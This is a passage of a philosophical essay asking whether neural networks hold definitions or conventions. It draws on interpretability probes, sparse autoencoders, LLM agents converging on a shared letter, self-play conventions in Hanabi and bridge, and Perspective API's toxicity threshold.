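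The trained network may still treat the two kinds of sentence differently. Training text doesn't label subjects and verbs either, yet models learn to make them agree. The text also contains plenty of indirect evidence about which sentences people treat as definitions. People respond to "Paris is in Italy" with a correction, but they may respond to "He's a married bachelor" by asking what the speaker means. A model that predicts both responses well has to learn some difference between the two cases. Arai and Tsugawa's point is about how models learn, and only experiments can show what the models have learned.

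### Looking for a difference inside the network

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, looked for a related difference in Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google. Lee used 17 groups of five statements. Each group had one problematic statement (such as one about a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle), three rewordings of it, and a coherent statement on the same topic (such as "A square is drawn inside a circle"). Lee recorded the network's internal activity after each statement and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from this activity whether the statement was coherent. On groups not used in its training, the probe's accuracy reached 79%, averaged over coherent and incoherent statements, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that used only the length or wording of the statements did little better than guessing.

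The model's answers were much less discriminating. When Lee asked it to classify the statements, it labelled 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. Lee also warns that every coherent statement was a comparison case, so the probe may have picked up something else these statements had in common. A bigger problem for the question about bachelors and Paris is that none of the four labels covered plain factual errors. The study compared incoherent statements with coherent ones, but we would need to compare "Bachelors are married" with "Paris is in Italy".

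Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes a study that came closer to this by comparing the internal states that commonplace, improbable and impossible sentences produced in several models. But an impossible event may break a law of nature without contradicting the meaning of any word. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares how models represent truth in different areas, including how they represent logical and empirical falsehoods, and describes the representations as distinct but partly overlapping. This overlap would fit Quine's view better than a sharp division would, although logical falsehoods need not depend on the definitions of words like "bachelor".

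Another approach is to look for the parts of a definition inside the network. Single nodes in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many nodes, called features. They find these with a second network, a sparse autoencoder. They train it to reproduce the language model's activity through a middle layer of thousands or millions of nodes, and penalize it for using many of them at once. It learns to represent each state of the language model with a few active nodes, each standing for one feature, and these features often correspond to something recognizable. One feature in a version of Claude corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers held it at a very high level, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

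If the activity for "bachelor" consisted of a feature for "unmarried" and one for "man", the network would contain something like a definition. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, considers whether features could be the parts of word meanings in this way. Quine's argument against analytic truths counts against the idea, because a list of such parts would give us analytic truths. Grindrod mentions a possible reply based on Chomsky's view that the existence of analytic truths is an empirical question. On that view, discovering features might provide the evidence that Quine thought was missing.

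Grindrod concludes that the features found so far are not suited to this role. Being able to rebuild a network's activity from features doesn't show that the features are parts of meanings. Someone could print each English word on a sheet of paper, cut the sheets into strips and build many words from the same strips, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. In one small model, four features stood out for the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. The strongest responded to forms of "grow", and the others to words ending in "-ing", to words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and to verbs involving the body. These features give some information about the word's role in the sentence, but they don't define "growing" in simpler terms.

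The features also depend on how researchers set up the autoencoder. A small one may have separate features for "blue" and "square", while a larger one may have a single feature for "blue square", because this lets it use fewer nodes at a time. For the same reason, an autoencoder with a feature for the name "Lily" may learn another for women's names other than "Lily". Some autoencoders have 34 million features, far more than there are words to define. These problems may have technical solutions, but for now the list of features is a poor guide to which truths hold by definition.

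Grindrod prefers a holistic view, on which a word's meaning in a model depends on how close the word is to other words. "Bachelor" may be close to "unmarried", but also to "apartment" and "party". Closeness comes in degrees, so we cannot use it alone to separate the definition of "bachelor" from common beliefs about bachelors.

### Which use explains the others

Horwich's test, which Topey summarizes, is one way to make this distinction. On this test, the dispositions that give a word its meaning are those that explain all our other dispositions to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "red". We apply the word to things that look a certain way in good light, and this explains why we apply it to blood and stop signs. But our habit of calling stop signs red doesn't explain why we call other things red.

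For a language model, the test would be whether going from "bachelor" to "unmarried" explains the rest of what the model does with the word "bachelor". It might explain why the model rarely mentions a bachelor's wife and why it stops calling a man a bachelor after his wedding, while a tendency to describe bachelors as untidy would explain neither.

Researchers could test this by changing the network so that the model stops inferring "unmarried" from "bachelor" but uses other words as before. They would then check how many of its other uses of "bachelor" had changed. Next they would undo that change, remove the association between "bachelor" and untidiness, and check whether the model still called bachelors unmarried. If "unmarried" fixes the meaning of "bachelor", removing that inference should affect most of the word's other uses, but the model should still infer "unmarried" after losing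 one of the other associations.

Researchers would also have to run this test on facts, much as in the editing experiment with the Eiffel Tower. After an edit that put Paris in Italy, the model might generate text in which Parisians speak Italian but the city still has the Louvre and the Seine. After several hundred such tests, the researchers could compare how widely the effects of each edit spread. If the sentences fell into two groups, with apparent definitions in one and facts in the other, this would be evidence of a difference in kind. If they were distributed evenly between the extremes, Quine's picture would fit the model better.

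A careless intervention could damage everything the model does with "bachelor", which would make it look as if all the uses depended on "unmarried". The researchers would have to check that the damage was specific, for example that the model now described bachelors as having wives but still used the word as a noun for a man. Editing one part of the model may also change a behaviour that a different part produced, as we saw with the Eiffel Tower.

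Horwich's test has difficulties with human language too. People first used "lobbying" because politicians met in the lobbies of buildings, so the meaning of "lobby" explains the newer word. But "lobbying" now has a meaning of its own and would keep it if people stopped calling those rooms lobbies. The encyclopedia therefore discusses a proposal that the other uses must still depend on the basic one. Intervening in a network tests for this present dependence, whatever the word's history. According to the encyclopedia, scientific terms such as "positron" may not have any small set of basic uses, because scientists revise many claims about them together. The test might then identify a definition of "bachelor" in a model but none of "positron".

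### Learned symmetry and built-in symmetry

Engineers build some rules into a network's structure, or architecture, before training begins. These may seem closer to definitions than anything in the weights.

Take a network that compares photographs of two children and estimates the probability that they are siblings. If Ann is Ben's sibling, then Ben is Ann's sibling, so the order of the photographs should make no difference. The encyclopedia lists a similar sentence about marriage among the apparent analytic truths: "If Bob is married to Sue, then Sue is married to Bob." Suppose that each photograph has been reduced to two numbers, p and q for the child on the left and r and s for the child on the right. A network that is free to learn any weights might end up with this formula:

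score = pr + 2ps + 2.1qr + qs − 2.05

Engineers would arrange the first four weights in a square, or matrix, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 2.1 and 1 in the bottom row. The matrix would be symmetric if the 2 and the 2.1 were equal. Let Ann's photograph be (1, 0) and Ben's (0, 1). With Ann on the left, only the second product is nonzero, and the score is 2 − 2.05 = −0.05, which gives a probability of 0.49. With Ben on the left, only the third product is nonzero, and the score is 2.1 − 2.05 = 0.05, which gives a probability of 0.51. If the network classifies two children as siblings when the probability is above one half, it classifies Ben as Ann's sibling but not Ann as Ben's.

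This will seldom happen. Swapping the photographs changes the score by only 0.1 × (ps − qr), so most pairs get the same verdict either way. An engineer can rule it out completely by using a single weight for both of the middle products:

score = pr + 2(ps + qr) + qs − 2.05

Ann and Ben now score −0.05 in either order. Training can still change the 2 to any other number, but no change to it will make the order matter.

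Suppose a clerical error in the training examples labels Ann and Ben as siblings in one order and as not siblings in the other. In the free network, training would raise the 2 and lower the 2.1 to fit the error. In the network with the shared weight, the two examples would push the same number in opposite directions and almost cancel out. The networks would differ in this way even if the free network had learned exactly 2 and 2, so that their outputs had matched for every pair. The built-in rule therefore resembles a stipulative definition in that no example counts against it, and it changes only if someone decides to rewrite the program.

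But an engineer can build in a false rule just as easily. Suppose we train the network with the shared weight to tell whether the person on the left is a parent of the person on the right. If it counts Mary as Ben's parent, it will also count Ben as Mary's parent, and no number of examples can correct this. That doesn't make parenthood symmetric by definition. A rule that no evidence can change may still be false, and if it is true, its truth need not come from the meanings of words. In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein compared the things we exempt from doubt to the hinges on which a door turns. They include facts about the world, such as that the earth existed long before we were born.

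Siblinghood is symmetric because of what people mean by "sibling". The engineer knew this and chose an architecture to match, so if the network contains a definition, it is the engineer's. An engineer could hardly build in a definition of "bachelor" the same way. A language model's architecture determines some things, such as which earlier words can influence the next one, but what the model does with both "bachelor" and "Paris" depends on learned weights.

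### Training a model on definitions

One could also train a model separately on definitions and on statements of fact, and compare the results. Amouhadi (2026), in *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object*, tried something similar with Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the model's original weights fixed and training small sets of additional weights, called adapters. One adapter was trained on 950 sentences, either tautologies, such as "If it is raining, it is raining", or definitions, such as "Every dog is a canine". The other was trained on 110 examples asserting that an invented object, Artifact Alpha, is both a square and a circle.

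Amouhadi then asked seven kinds of question about the object, with 500 trials for the original model and 500 for each adapter. The original model's answers combined the two shapes, for example into a cylinder, in 9.0% of trials. After training on the conflicting assertions, this fell to 1.0%, and the share of answers that gave just one of the shapes rose from 3.6% to 30.8%. Amouhadi concludes that training on a contradiction suppressed the model's ability to resolve it creatively.

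We can learn little about definitions from this, because Amouhadi gives no corresponding figures for the adapter trained on them. The paper does report that the internal activity of the three versions was easy to tell apart. But any two adapters may produce different internal activity, and these two were also trained on different amounts of text and with different settings, including a step size ten times larger for the conflicting assertions. Those assertions are also poor examples of statements of fact, since the meanings of "square" and "circle" already rule out a flat figure being both.

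A better experiment would use two invented words and the same training settings for both. Some texts would introduce a "dax" as a red cup by definition, and others would report that every "fep" found so far has been a red cup. The researchers would then tell the model about two green cups, one that somebody calls a dax and one that somebody calls a fep. If the model had learned the difference, it should answer that the first cup is not really a dax, but that feps are not always red. The researchers should also remove words such as "by definition" from some of the texts to find out whether the model relies on them. Success would show that the model can handle definitions as people do, although people would still have defined "dax".

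### A model that drops carries

A model would have a definition of its own only if it used a word in its own way and was right to do so. A model might, for example, add each column of digits correctly but never carry. Asked for 47 + 38, it would add 7 and 8 to get 15, write down the 5, drop the 1, then add 4 and 3 and answer 75. It would get 23 + 45 right, because that sum requires no carrying.

Warren holds that the rules a community of speakers follows fix the meaning of its terms. If the same is true of a model, this answer is correct in the model's own language, as was the earlier inference from a wet street to rain. The model's "+" would mean addition without carrying. That operation is coherent, since it gives a definite result for every pair of numbers, and the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

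But the same reasoning would excuse any consistent error, and the rest of the model's behaviour may count against it. Suppose the model also generates the statements that "+" gives the total number of things in two collections, and that 47 apples and 38 apples make 85 apples. Dropping carries doesn't explain its other uses of "+", so by Horwich's test it is a poor candidate for the meaning. If the model dropped carries everywhere, even when describing the results of counting, the test would give more support to a private meaning.

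A stronger reply is that the model learned "+" from us. The encyclopedia describes theories on which a word's meaning depends partly on its causes and on other speakers, not only on how one speaker is disposed to use it. In an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a patient tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient is wrong. He is using the common word, not a private one that would make his claim true, and he accepts the doctor's correction.

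A model may not defer to anyone as the patient does, but its use of "+" also comes from how people use it. Fodor suggested that mistaken uses of a word depend on correct ones, and not the other way round. People call a cow a horse on a dark night only because they also use "horse" for horses. Likewise, the model wrongly produces 75 after "47 + 38 =" only because people use these symbols for addition and wrote the texts from which it learned most of the procedure. People would add the same way if the model had never existed.

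The answer is also wrong for the purposes of the person who asked. If she owes 47 dollars on one bill and 38 on another, a payment of 75 will leave her ten dollars short. If the model had learned from a community that used "+" for addition without carrying, and was answering one of its members, 75 would be correct, but by that community's definition and not by the model's.

The same applies to "Bachelors are unmarried". If any English sentence is true by definition, this one is, and it remains so when a model prints it. If a model printed "Bachelors are married" just as consistently, readers should conclude that it had learned English badly, and would have no reason to think it had redefined the word.

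## Conventions between models, and between models and people

A convention belongs to a group, so a model can take part in one only with other models or with people. David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention* explains why groups have conventions. Suppose two friends want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's. They can't reach each other, and neither cares which restaurant it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives each of them a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. If one friend thinks the other will go to Luigi's with probability p, her expected payoff is p at Luigi's and 1 − p at Fabio's, so she should go to Luigi's if p is above one half. Each friend's choice depends entirely on what they expect the other to do.

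Game theorists call this a coordination problem. For Lewis, a convention is a solution to a recurring coordination problem. Nobody has to propose the solution or put it into words. If the friends happened to meet at Luigi's last week, each has a reason to go there again and to expect the other to do the same. David Hume gave a similar example in the eighteenth century, of two men who row a boat in time with each other without having agreed to.

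### Lewis's conditions

On Lewis's definition, a pattern of behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention of a group if it meets six conditions:

1. *Conformity.* Everyone follows the pattern.
2. *Expectation.* Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. *Similar preferences.* Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. *Conditional preference.* If all the members but one follow the pattern, everyone prefers that the last one follow it too.
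5. *Alternative.* There is another pattern, incompatible with this one, that everyone would prefer in the same way if nearly everyone followed it.
6. *Common knowledge.* Everyone knows that the other conditions hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on.

Lewis eventually allowed occasional exceptions. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes the core of the account more simply, saying that conventions correspond to equilibria of a coordination game. At an equilibrium, neither player wants to switch, given what the other is doing. The conditional preference adds that each player also wants the others to conform. For example, a driver in the United States wants to keep to the right and wants every other driver to do so too.

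Quine doubted that an unstated convention adds anything to behaving alike. Lewis answers by appealing to people's expectations and preferences. People who have a convention would change their behavior if they expected others to change theirs.

To apply these conditions to a language model, we can treat it as a member of the group that writes English and take the use of "vixen" for female foxes as the pattern. The model conforms to this pattern, and the pattern has alternatives, since French speakers use "renarde" equally well. The other conditions are harder to judge.

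One could call a model's predictions expectations about other writers, since training has fitted them to what people write. But for Lewis, people follow a convention partly because they expect others to, so it matters whether the model would use a word differently if it had evidence that the other party would. Breathing does not adapt to other people in this way, but chatbots pass simple versions of the test. They usually answer a French question in French, and if a user explains that "vixen" is a military rank in her story, they can use it that way.

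Whether a chatbot prefers to match its user is less clear. French questions in the training text mostly had French answers, so a chatbot that continues texts in the usual way would answer in French even without such a preference. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a case where matching a partner is useful but the training text does not indicate which choice will match.

Common knowledge is the condition a model is least likely to meet, because it requires knowing what others know about one's own knowledge. But it may exclude people too. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language still seems conventional. So a model's failure to meet this condition is weak evidence against its having conventions. Lewis also allowed that a pattern can be conventional to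 a degree, depending on how far a group meets the conditions.

In 1975 Lewis revised the account to cover beliefs as well as actions. He replaced the conditional preference with a requirement that expecting others to conform gives everyone a good reason to conform. He then proposed that a group uses a language if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. Under this convention, speakers try not to utter sentences that are false in the language, and hearers believe what they are told. People believe much of what chatbots print, but a chatbot is truthful in Lewis's sense only if it tries to avoid false sentences, and that depends on whether it has intentions.

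### Copying a precedent

In *Language Conventions Made Simple*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan defines a convention as a reproduced pattern that spreads partly because of the weight of precedent, rather than because it works better than the alternatives. Her definition does not refer to expectations, preferences or knowledge.

A pattern is reproduced if a different earlier instance would have led to a correspondingly different later one. The other condition is that people repeat the pattern mainly because others have done it before. Shaking hands meets this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a contrasting example of people who learn from their parents to loosen a stuck jar lid in hot water. They copy the pattern but keep using it because it works, so it is not a convention. The pattern need not be regular, and there may be a convention of sending thank-you notes after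 dinner parties although few people still send them.

Language models seem to meet these conditions easily. If English texts had used "vixen" for female goats, a model trained on them would have done so too, regardless of whether the word was a good choice.

But this is equally true of the advice about jars. A person who recommends hot water may have seen it work, but a model that has only learned to predict text recommends it because people have written about it. If we consider only how the model came to produce a sentence, "Paris is in France" would be as conventional as the name "Paris". To separate them, we have to consider why people wrote what the model learned from. They wrote that Paris is in France because it is, but they called the city "Paris" because others already did. So Millikan's distinction still applies to the model's sentences, but it depends on the history of the people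 who wrote the texts.

The mail filter's rule does not qualify as a convention. Nobody had followed the rule of three earlier messages per link before training produced it, so there was no precedent to copy. Each copy of the filter's file reproduces the rule, but companies presumably install the filter because it catches junk, not because other companies use it. A company that installed it only because its competitors had would come closer to following a convention, but that convention would be about which filter to use.

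### Whether a model's words mean anything

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) uses Millikan's theory to argue that language models use words meaningfully. On this theory, people keep reproducing a word or grammatical form because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs, which they do by corresponding to possible states of affairs, much as a bee's dance corresponds to the location of nectar. An individual sentence gets its function from this history, so it has that function regardless of what the speaker was thinking and even if nobody believes it.

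A language model's sentence can belong to the same history, because the past use of its words explains why the model prints them. If an ant crawling on a beach happened to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned", its line would mean nothing, because the past use of those words would not explain the line's shape.

This argument may be too broad. A much simpler program that chose each word by looking up which word most often follows the previous one would also be reproducing words because people had used them. Grindrod excludes this program because its analysis is too shallow to capture why people used a word on a given occasion, whereas a large model's training picks up many of the factors involved. That difference is plausible, but it is one of degree, and Millikan's idea of copying does not by itself determine how much analysis is enough. Grindrod also accepts that past use explains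 a model's words differently from how it explains a person's.

Sceptics compare language models to parrots, which can reproduce the sound of a sentence without meaning anything by it. One argument for this view concerns intentions. When a woman who has named her dog Castro says "Castro is hungry", her intention seems to make the remark about the dog rather than the Cuban leader. If every use of a name requires such an intention, and models have none, the names they print refer to nothing.

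Grindrod replies that intentions may be necessary to set up a convention but not each time somebody follows it. The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished producers of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing directly, from consumers, who rely on information the producers pass on. Everyone alive today is only a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we can still use it to refer to him. Grindrod proposes that models are consumers of every name they use. This modifies Evans's view, because Evans thought that consumers must also intend to take part in the practice. Grindrod's proposal also leaves difficult cases, such as the word "that", whose reference often depends on a gesture or on what the speaker has in mind.

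Even if Grindrod is right, the conventions belong to people, and models depend on them as other consumers do. But consumers can sometimes change a practice. Grindrod mentions an influential ancient historian who spreads a falsehood about Aristotle. Similarly, if chatbots began to use a word in a new sense and people copied it, the models would have set the precedent for a new convention between models and people.

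### Agreeing on a letter

Models can also establish a convention among themselves when the training text does not determine which option to choose. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* with groups of 24 copies of the same model. They ran the test on four models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Claude-3.5-Sonnet.

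At each step, two randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters without communicating. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents choosing at random would match one time in ten, so each could expect 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to maximize its own points and a list of its last five interactions, with both players' choices and scores. The letters appeared in a new random order each time, so that the agents could not match by always taking the first one. The prompt contained no mention of a group.

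All four kinds of group converged on a single letter. Three of the models did so by the fifteenth round, while the oldest, Llama-2-70b-Chat, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

Some letters were more likely to win than others. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they converged on A, which most of them had chosen at the start. A preference could also emerge in a group whose members had none at first. Llama-3.1 agents choosing between Q and M took M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which is consistent with chance. They almost always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. But by the third interaction they were choosing M 56.3% of the time. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went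 back to Q in only 45%. As M became more common, choosing it succeeded more often, so it spread further.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how stable the conventions were by adding committed agents, which always chose the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% for the weaker convention among Llama-3-70B agents to 67% among Llama-2 agents. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%. Groups of Llama-3.1 agents that started with the weaker convention abandoned it even without committed agents.

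This last result affects whether the letter is a convention, because Lewis required a convention to have an alternative that everyone would prefer to keep if nearly everyone followed it. If a group always drifts from Q to M, then Q hardly counts as such an alternative, and choosing M is hardly a convention in his sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals to treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, depending on how likely a solution is to emerge and to last. On that view, the letters are more conventional in some of these groups than in others.

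Most of the groups came close to meeting Lewis's other conditions, with some help from the experimenters, who prompted the agents to predict a player's next choice and gave them points for matching. The agents conformed, and the points gave them a reason to match, if following an instruction to maximize points counts as having a preference. But they lacked common knowledge, because they did not know that the group existed. Millikan's account fits better, because agents copied the letters their partners had used, and no letter had any advantage apart from its past use.

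But the agreement on a letter depended on the records of past interactions in each prompt. The weights stayed the same throughout the experiment, so the choice of letter was not a learned rule. If the experimenters had deleted the records, the group would have had to start again and might have settled on another letter. The convention is also easy to state, since anyone reading the records can tell which letter everybody chooses.

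### Conventions that strangers do not share

Self-play is a better example of a convention that exists only in the weights. Copies of a network practise a game with one another, and training adjusts the weights to improve their joint score. Researchers have studied this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. Two copies might learn that a hint about red means "discard your oldest card", while copies from another training run might learn to give a hint about blue that meaning. Each network then plays well with its own copies but can play very badly with a network from another run.

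In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues used a game with ten levers to explain why a convention learned with one partner can fail with another. Two players each choose a lever and are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 dollar and the tenth pays 90 cents. A pair that practises together can settle on one of the nine and earn a dollar every time. But two players who practised with different partners will probably have settled on different levers. If each is equally likely to have learned any of the nine, they match one time in nine and earn about 11 cents on average. They would earn 90 cents if both chose the tenth lever, which they could do without having practised together because it is the only one that stands out.

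The researchers' method, Other-Play, makes this the better choice during training. It randomly relabels interchangeable things for one partner, such as the nine levers or the colours in Hanabi. A habit like "always take the third lever" then stops helping, because the third lever for one player may be the seventh for the other. In Hanabi, this improved scores when networks from separate training runs played together and when networks played with people.

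The private conventions that Other-Play removes are the clearest examples of learned rules that are also conventions. A pair of networks trained together could have done as well with another lever, and no human text explains why they chose the one they did. During training, each network comes to choose a lever because its partner already does, which is what Millikan means by the weight of precedent. It is less certain that these conventions meet Lewis's conditions. Each network's choice depended on its partner's during training, but afterwards a network may keep pulling its usual lever even if its partner never does so again, whereas a person following a convention in Lewis's sense would soon stop.

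Being a convention does not make such a rule any more useful to outsiders. A new partner who does not know that a red hint means "discard" will misunderstand it. People who join a card club, by contrast, can usually ask what its conventions are.

### Bidding in bridge

In contract bridge, players have a right to know what a partnership's conventions are, and they can ask. Two pairs of partners compete, and each player can see only their own 13 cards. Before playing, they bid for the right to choose the trump suit by offering to win a certain number of tricks. A bid of "one heart" offers to win seven tricks with hearts as trumps, and is also a message to the bidder's partner about their hand. In *BridgeHand2Vec Bridge Hand Representation*, Sztyber-Betley, Kołodziej and colleagues say that as an opening bid it commonly means "at least 5 hearts and at least 12 HCP". HCP stands for high-card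 points, with four for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack.

Bridge partners could use a different bid for the same hands, as long as both did so. They are therefore solving a coordination problem of the kind Lewis described, but their opponents hear the bids too. Law 40 of the game's international rules requires partners to make their understandings available to their opponents. According to *Partnership Understandings*, the text of this law on the website of the Polish bridge federation (PZBS), partners can reach an understanding explicitly, through discussion, or implicitly, through shared experience. If a pair fails to disclose either kind and this harms the opponents, the opponents are entitled to an adjusted score.

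This is the 2017 edition of the law, which the World Bridge Federation announced in *2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge approved* (2017). The federation began collecting suggestions for the next edition in *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2027* (2022).

The Irish bridge association's tournament regulations are even stricter about unclear explanations (CBAI, 2024). Players must show that they described their method clearly enough, and any doubt counts against them. Opponents are also entitled to know any conditions attached to a bid. A player who answered "I know what my partner means, but I can't explain it" would therefore be admitting to a violation.

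### A stated opening and a learned boundary

A network that has learned to bid in bridge divides the 635,013,559,600 possible hands among 36 possible openings, counting a pass. The hands on which it opens one heart may have no short description. The rule might usually require 12 points but allow 11 if the hearts include the ten and the nine, unless a king is the only card in its suit, with many more small adjustments like these.

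The stated rule lets opponents reason about cards they cannot see. The deck has 13 hearts and 40 points. If an opponent with four hearts and 13 points hears somebody open one heart, she can deduce that the other two players have at most four hearts and 15 points between them. If the rule only approximates what the bidder does, her deduction may be wrong and may lead her to play the wrong card.

Human players do not follow their stated rules exactly either. Sztyber-Betley and colleagues asked seven skilled players to choose the best opening bid for 1,213 random hands, using the Polish Club system. The researchers then wrote a program that applied the system's rules about points and suit lengths. On the 213 hands kept for testing, it agreed with the players 81% of the time. Their best neural network reached 79%, and a program that always passed would have reached 54%. The players also considered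 things that are hard to formalize, such as how well the cards in a suit work together, and they often disagreed with one another.

Law 40 makes some allowance for this. Players need not explain inferences they draw from general knowledge of the game, and they may depart from their announced system as long as their partners have no more reason than the opponents to expect it. But if a player does so repeatedly, the partner comes to expect it, and the departures become an implicit understanding that the pair must disclose.

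These allowances would do little to help a network that learned through self-play, if the law applied to programs as it does to people. Suppose its operator announced the usual rule for one heart, but the network also opened one heart on some hands with 11 points. Its partner is a copy of the same network and was trained with those openings, so its bids take them into account from the first deal, while the opponents have heard only the announcement. The operator also could not appeal to general knowledge of the game, because the network learned by practicing with its own copies.

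In 2023 Sztyber-Betley and colleagues knew of no commercial bridge program that used deep learning to bid. The leading programs, including WBridge5, followed fixed rules based on human systems, although researchers had reported several learned systems that bid better than WBridge5. Sztyber-Betley and colleagues suggested that the duty to disclose a bidding system might be one reason, since it is difficult to disclose the system of a network that nobody can interpret. Companies might also have avoided learned bidding because customers wanted programs that used a system they already knew.

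Publishing the weights would not solve the problem. Opponents would have to run the network to find out what a bid meant, and Law 40 forbids aids to calculation during the game unless the organizers permit them.

### What sample hands could disclose

A program could instead show opponents examples of hands on which the network makes a certain bid. To find them, it would deal random hands, give each to the network and keep those on which it bids one heart. The skilled players opened one heart on 86 of their 1,213 hands, so if the network opened one heart about as often, roughly one hand in 14 would qualify. The program could quickly collect a hundred examples and summarize them, for instance by counting how many had five hearts and how many had fewer than 12 points.

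Examples can miss exceptions. If 5% of the network's one-heart openings have only four hearts, the chance that 20 random examples include none of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 examples it is about 0.6%. The stated rule excludes such openings entirely, but no number of random examples can guarantee that the network never makes one. A list of hands that qualify also doesn't show how close other hands came to qualifying.

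Sztyber-Betley and colleagues developed a way to choose more informative examples. They trained a network to predict how many tricks two partners could win, and made it compress each hand into eight numbers as an intermediate step. Hands with similar numbers should be similarly useful in play, even if they share few cards. One can then search the players' collection for the hands most similar to a doubtful one.

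One of their doubtful hands has the ace, king and four low cards in spades, but only 10 points in all. It is too weak to open one spade by the rules, though many players would do so because the spades are so good. These were the four most similar hands, with the players' choices:

| Spades | Hearts | Diamonds | Clubs | Points | Opening | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Q J 10 6 | J 7 3 | 9 8 6 4 | J | 9 | Pass | 1.165 |
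| K Q 10 7 3 | A 7 4 | J 9 7 6 | Q | 12 | One spade | 1.169 |
| K J 10 9 7 | Q 9 6 3 | A 6 5 | 9 | 10 | Pass | 1.325 |
| A Q 8 7 4 3 | 9 3 | 10 3 2 | 10 6 | 6 | Two diamonds | 1.369 |

In this system, a bid of two diamonds shows a weak hand with six spades or six hearts. The examples show that the hand is close to a boundary, which the stated rule does not. Opponents could learn the same kind of thing about a network from pairs of similar hands that it bids differently. They would still have to guess how it bids other hands, because many different boundaries would fit the same examples.

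Organizers could decide that this is enough, because Law 40 lets them choose how partners disclose their methods. They could also ban a learned system, since the law lets them forbid any understanding they class as special, including one that many players in the tournament might not readily understand.

Bidding has also remained a weak point for some programs. In 2022 a program from NukkAI beat human champions at bridge, but the AI researcher Noam Brown objected that it had not had to bid, which he called the hardest part (Fortune, 2022). *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test from September 2026 in which agents designed for many different games played complete deals against WBridge5. Agents that combined search with a neural network won only 5.0% to 5.6% of the deals. Agents that combined search with hand-evaluation rules instead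 won 10.3% to 15.7% but lost more points on average, because some versions kept bidding for contracts they could not make. These were not specialized bridge programs, so the test does not show whether learned bidding is still worse than fixed rules, or whether disclosure is still the reason commercial programs don't use it.

A person who partners with a learned system needs an explanation even more than the opponents do, because she has to make bids herself. Sztyber-Betley and colleagues mention a network that its developers first trained on WBridge5's bids so that it could cooperate with people. Such a network starts from conventions that people have already written down, which a human partner can learn before the game.

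## Using a model's output as the definition of a term

Players could agree to call any hand on which a bidding network opens one heart "a heart hand", even if the network's rule has no short description. This agreement would give them a definition, whether or not anything is true by definition for the network. The mail company defined "suspect" in the same way. Such a definition matters more when people already use the word and care what it covers, as with "toxic", "poor" or "creditworthy".

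### The case for a definition by model

Since 2017 Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered a free service called Perspective API, which gives a comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers often labeled a comment toxic if it scored above a cutoff such as 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the field's working definition of toxicity was reduced to one system's threshold. Nobody had openly decided on this definition, but a website could openly adopt one like it by publishing a weights file, together with the program that runs it, and announcing that "toxic" in its rules means scoring above 0.7.

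This would be a proper stipulative definition. It settles how to use the word, because the file and the program determine a score for every comment they can process. Two moderators may never agree on whether a sarcastic compliment is rude, but they can run the model and agree on whether the compliment scores above 0.7. The definition also establishes no facts about comments beyond those stated using the word.

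A model's rule can define a term for the people who use the model, even if nobody can put the rule into words. Until 2019, scientists defined the kilogram as the mass of a particular metal cylinder kept near Paris. They only had to identify the cylinder and compare other things with it, not describe its mass in other terms. The website's announcement is likewise a short sentence that anyone can understand, although the rule it refers to exists only in the weights. This doesn't settle whether the model's users should want such a definition.

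### A model that cannot be wrong

Hartmann and colleagues describe several faults in Perspective. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. An early version rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text.

If toxicity is whatever the model scores above 0.7, none of these is a fault. The Hindi insult is not toxic, the man's description of himself is toxic, and an insult that begins at the six-hundredth character makes no difference to whether a comment is toxic. As with "suspect", people could call the definition useless, but they couldn't say the verdicts were false.

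Jigsaw did not intend this. It defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. The people who labelled the training examples worked from instructions that let them mark a comment as toxic if it met either half of that definition. Hartmann and colleagues can criticize this mismatch only because Jigsaw's written definition, not the model, determines what the scores should measure.

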